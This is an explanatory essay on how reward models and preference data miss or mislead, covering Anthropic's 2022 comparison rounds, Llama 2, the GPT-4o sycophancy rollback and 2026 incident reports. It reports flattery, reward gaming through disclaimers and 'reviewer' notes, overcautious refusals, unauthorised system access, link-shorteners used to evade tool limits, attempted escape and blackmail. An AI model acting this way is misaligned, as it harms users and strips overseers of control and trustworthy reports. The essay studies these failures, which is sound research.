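An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the reward model. Human judges confirmed 83% of the errors that Bukharin and colleagues' search found in the Llama-based 70-billion-parameter reward model, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama model confirmed only 24%. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule for the AI judge, which had to prefer the same response regardless of the order in which the two were shown. But DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% under the same rule, so the choice of judge mattered a lot.

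### Whether fixes carry over to new variants

Training on one set of failures often helps with similar ones. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier caught many of the passages that its earlier versions had missed. Passages that the final version missed were also nearly as effective against the earlier versions, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had not covered.

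Improvement on related variants can be uneven. Pathmanathan and Huang's reward model became more robust to three of the four changes they tested but slightly less robust to the fourth, writing harmful words in capitals. Bukharin and colleagues found that responses scored wrongly by one of their three large reward models were rarely scored wrongly by another, so comparisons that target one model's errors may not correct its successor's.

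Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite years of work on them. They also found new biases related to particular models' writing styles and the order of answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrects known biases by editing the reward model without retraining it, and raised scores on three benchmarks by 7 to 18 percentage points on average. But the most effective corrections varied by reward model and dataset.

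A test of whether a reward model generalises to new kinds of failure should leave whole kinds out of the training data, not just some examples of each. For instance, a team could train on comparisons involving padding and flattery, then test on false confidence, using red-teamers who did not help collect the training data. If the reward model improves only on padding and flattery, the team will also need comparisons involving false confidence.

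## What developers of deployed systems report

Companies that release language models have published accounts of how they collect comparisons, where gaps later appeared and how they closed them. These accounts seldom show whether a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons would also have closed those gaps, because developers usually change the data, the model and the training settings together.

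### Three rounds of comparisons at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the comparisons behind an early Anthropic assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In separate red-teaming conversations, they picked the more harmful one. The data came in three rounds:

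| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N, usually with sixteen candidates | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The team added the last round because its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few comparisons. A policy trained to score highly writes responses in that range, which crowdworkers can then compare. But this training makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

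The final reward model had trained on all three rounds, so the falling accuracies in the table don't measure what happens when comparisons go out of date. Bai and colleagues think accuracy fell because good responses are harder to tell apart. The last round also supplied less than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons, which may have contributed.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first round and another on the same number drawn equally from all three rounds. They then trained a policy against each with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had seen the mixture. So the kind of comparison mattered, not just the number. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of best-of-N sampling. Bai and colleagues also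 suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, so the later judgements may have been more reliable.

That experiment held model size fixed. To study the effect of size, the team split the comparisons from the first two rounds in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used for optimisation gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust in this test.

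But both halves contained the same kinds of response, so the result provides little evidence about gaps they share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

One gap in data coverage came from the red-teaming instructions. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there, so beyond the first turn the data contained little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough for a high score, and early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team instead wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

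The original 42,000 red-teaming comparisons covered harmful requests well but had poor coverage of good answers to them. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the resulting problem, but it didn't supply the missing judgements, so Bai and colleagues planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead of the worst.

### Weekly batches for Llama 2

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes 1,418,091 comparisons, gathered in weekly batches and used to train five successive versions of its chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt and compared two responses to it. Meta generated the two responses with different variants of the model to make them more varied.

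Before each new round of training Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest version of the model. Its stated reason was that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when a new version writes differently from the ones people judged. The team supports this claim by citing earlier research rather than its own measurements, so the passage is better evidence of what the developers believed and did than of how fast accuracy falls.

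The final reward models picked the response annotators preferred in 63.2% of held-out comparisons for helpfulness and 64.5% for safety. Close pairs lowered these averages. Accuracy was 80.7% for helpfulness and 94.3% for safety when annotators had rated the preferred response "significantly better", but about 55% for both when they had rated it negligibly better or were unsure.

GPT-4, which had not been trained on Meta's comparisons, picked the response annotators preferred in 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. Its general ability did not make up for the missing comparisons here, although the test favoured Meta's reward models because they had learned from annotators following the same guidelines.

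Meta also trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Larger models were more accurate with a similar amount of data, more data generally raised accuracy too, and neither trend had levelled off. These results agree with Stiennon and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, but held-out pairs from the same collection mostly test familiar kinds of response. A more direct way to test whether size can replace fresh comparisons would be to train reward models of several sizes on the early batches alone, then measure their accuracy on responses from later versions. The 1,000 comparisons that Meta held out from each batch could be used for this test.

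Training only on fresh data can also leave gaps. Meta trained the third version of its chat model only on the highest-scoring responses from the second, which made it worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. The missing data were training examples for the policy, not comparisons, but a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons could lose earlier distinctions in the same way. Meta kept public comparisons in its reward models' training data, partly because it thought they might help the models generalise.

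Meta left out every comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people would prefer the safer response. As a result, whenever the reward model's training data paired a safe response with an unsafe one, the safe one was marked as preferred. This protects against careless labels, but it also removes evidence about when annotators thought a refusal went too far.

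### Plentiful feedback that favoured flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. Changes to memory and the use of fresher data may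 also have contributed.

If the primary signal had restrained sycophancy, OpenAI's training already contained some information against it. User feedback was probably not scarce either, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, but the ratings rewarded the wrong kind of response.

A small shift in how signals are weighted can change a policy's behaviour. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 unit above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 2 units ahead. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.4. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both replies equally often, the best policy produces the flattering reply about 2% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

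Neither more ratings of the same kind nor a larger reward model would correct this preference for flattery, just as neither would correct a bad habit that annotators share.

OpenAI's release process also had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its guidelines already discouraged the behaviour. The update generally did well on the other offline tests. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which could share the training signal's bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

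The ratings were immediate, so however many there were, they also did not reflect what happened after the conversation. A user who likes being encouraged to quit a job gives a thumbs-up before finding out how the decision turns out. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Developers can tell missing data from misleading data by asking the same kind of people who made the original comparisons to judge the problematic responses under the same instructions. If their judgements contradict the reward model's scores, comparisons were missing and collecting more will help. If their judgements agree with the scores but the behaviour is still harmful, the developer has to change what the judges are asked, who the judges are, or how much weight their answers receive.

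Lambert raises the possibility of having someone other than the prompt's author judge the responses, so that flattery has less effect. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 both wrote the prompts and judged the responses. Bai and colleagues noticed that these workers also often preferred answers containing broken web links, and more judgements by the same people would have reinforced that preference.

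OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither post reports retraining the model without the users' ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

### Buying comparisons from vendors

Developers now often buy comparisons from specialist companies. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for around six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first batches help both sides settle the instructions, and the developer expects to discard more of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

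Annotation schedules make it harder to keep comparisons current. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and developers have to book experts in mathematics or programming well in advance. If the new policy isn't ready when the annotators are, the team can't always postpone. It may have to pay for judgements of responses from a model it has little confidence in, and comparisons that don't fit its training pipeline quickly become outdated. A developer can have poor coverage of its current policy even with a large labelling budget.

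According to Lambert, professional workforces produce datasets for the most popular models, but the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the latest ones is unknown. Much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and solving tasks at the limit of what models can do. Applications also ask users to choose between two responses. Some developers may train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models.

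Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outside researchers therefore can't take a leading model's comparisons, train a larger reward model on them, and test whether it avoids a known failure.

### Finding rare actions and tracing their causes

Some of the most detailed reports from 2026 are about models that use software tools. Much of these models' training takes place in reinforcement learning environments, each of which gives the model a task and rewards it for completing the task. The rewards don't have to come from human comparisons, but like human comparisons, they can be missing or misleading.

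In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

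Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic initially missed the fourth incident because it had not scanned the transcripts that contained it. The wider search that found it still relied on the first scan to flag a case and on Claude to recognise it. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that rate is a poor measure of risk because all four happened in tests built by a single outside partner, where the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The rate in those tests must have been far higher.

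A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists less severe actions, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Annotators who compare only final answers could miss actions like these, so comparisons need to show the model's actions as well as its answers.

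Anthropic suspects that faulty training rewards contributed to the July incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this idea, in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree.

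This experiment kept the model fixed and changed its training, a comparison that accounts of incidents rarely include. A model given the same amount of training in sound environments would have been a closer comparison. The result shows that misleading rewards can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the July incidents. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of alignment problems.

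Anthropic had already been correcting its training environments. In February it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned none. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

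Human review missed some problems because new environments were arriving faster than Anthropic could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A reward model with more parameters would not fix an environment that rewards cheating.

Models can also learn unwanted behaviour from pretraining. Anthropic traced blackmail by Claude in earlier tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer behave this way. If its explanation is right, later training had not removed the influence of that text, much as reward model training did not remove preferences for "love" or "freedom" in experiments by Christian and colleagues.

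### Teaching reasons for unfamiliar cases

Developers can't collect judgements of every situation, so they may try to teach a model the reasons behind the judgements they do collect. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026 when it updated its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version organises its guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent.

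Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that bears directly on the GPT-4o case. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail in cases people did not fully anticipate. The Spec asks the model to consider how a user might respond after more thought, without treating that guess as the user's decision. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email.

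A general rule can cover many cases. The Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation. Teaching this rule through comparisons would require examples from many kinds of task, and the reward model might still not learn the general rule from them.

Reasons fill gaps as the linear rule did in the three-response example, and they help only if they are right. A model can also learn a sound principle and apply it wrongly, especially when two principles conflict. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If the honest reply in an example is also the caring one, a model can't learn from that example which principle should take priority when the two conflict.

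Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values. To test whether such training reduces the number of judgements needed, OpenAI could train two copies of a model on the same comparisons, add the reasons to one copy's data, and have people judge both copies on conflicts that appear in neither training set.
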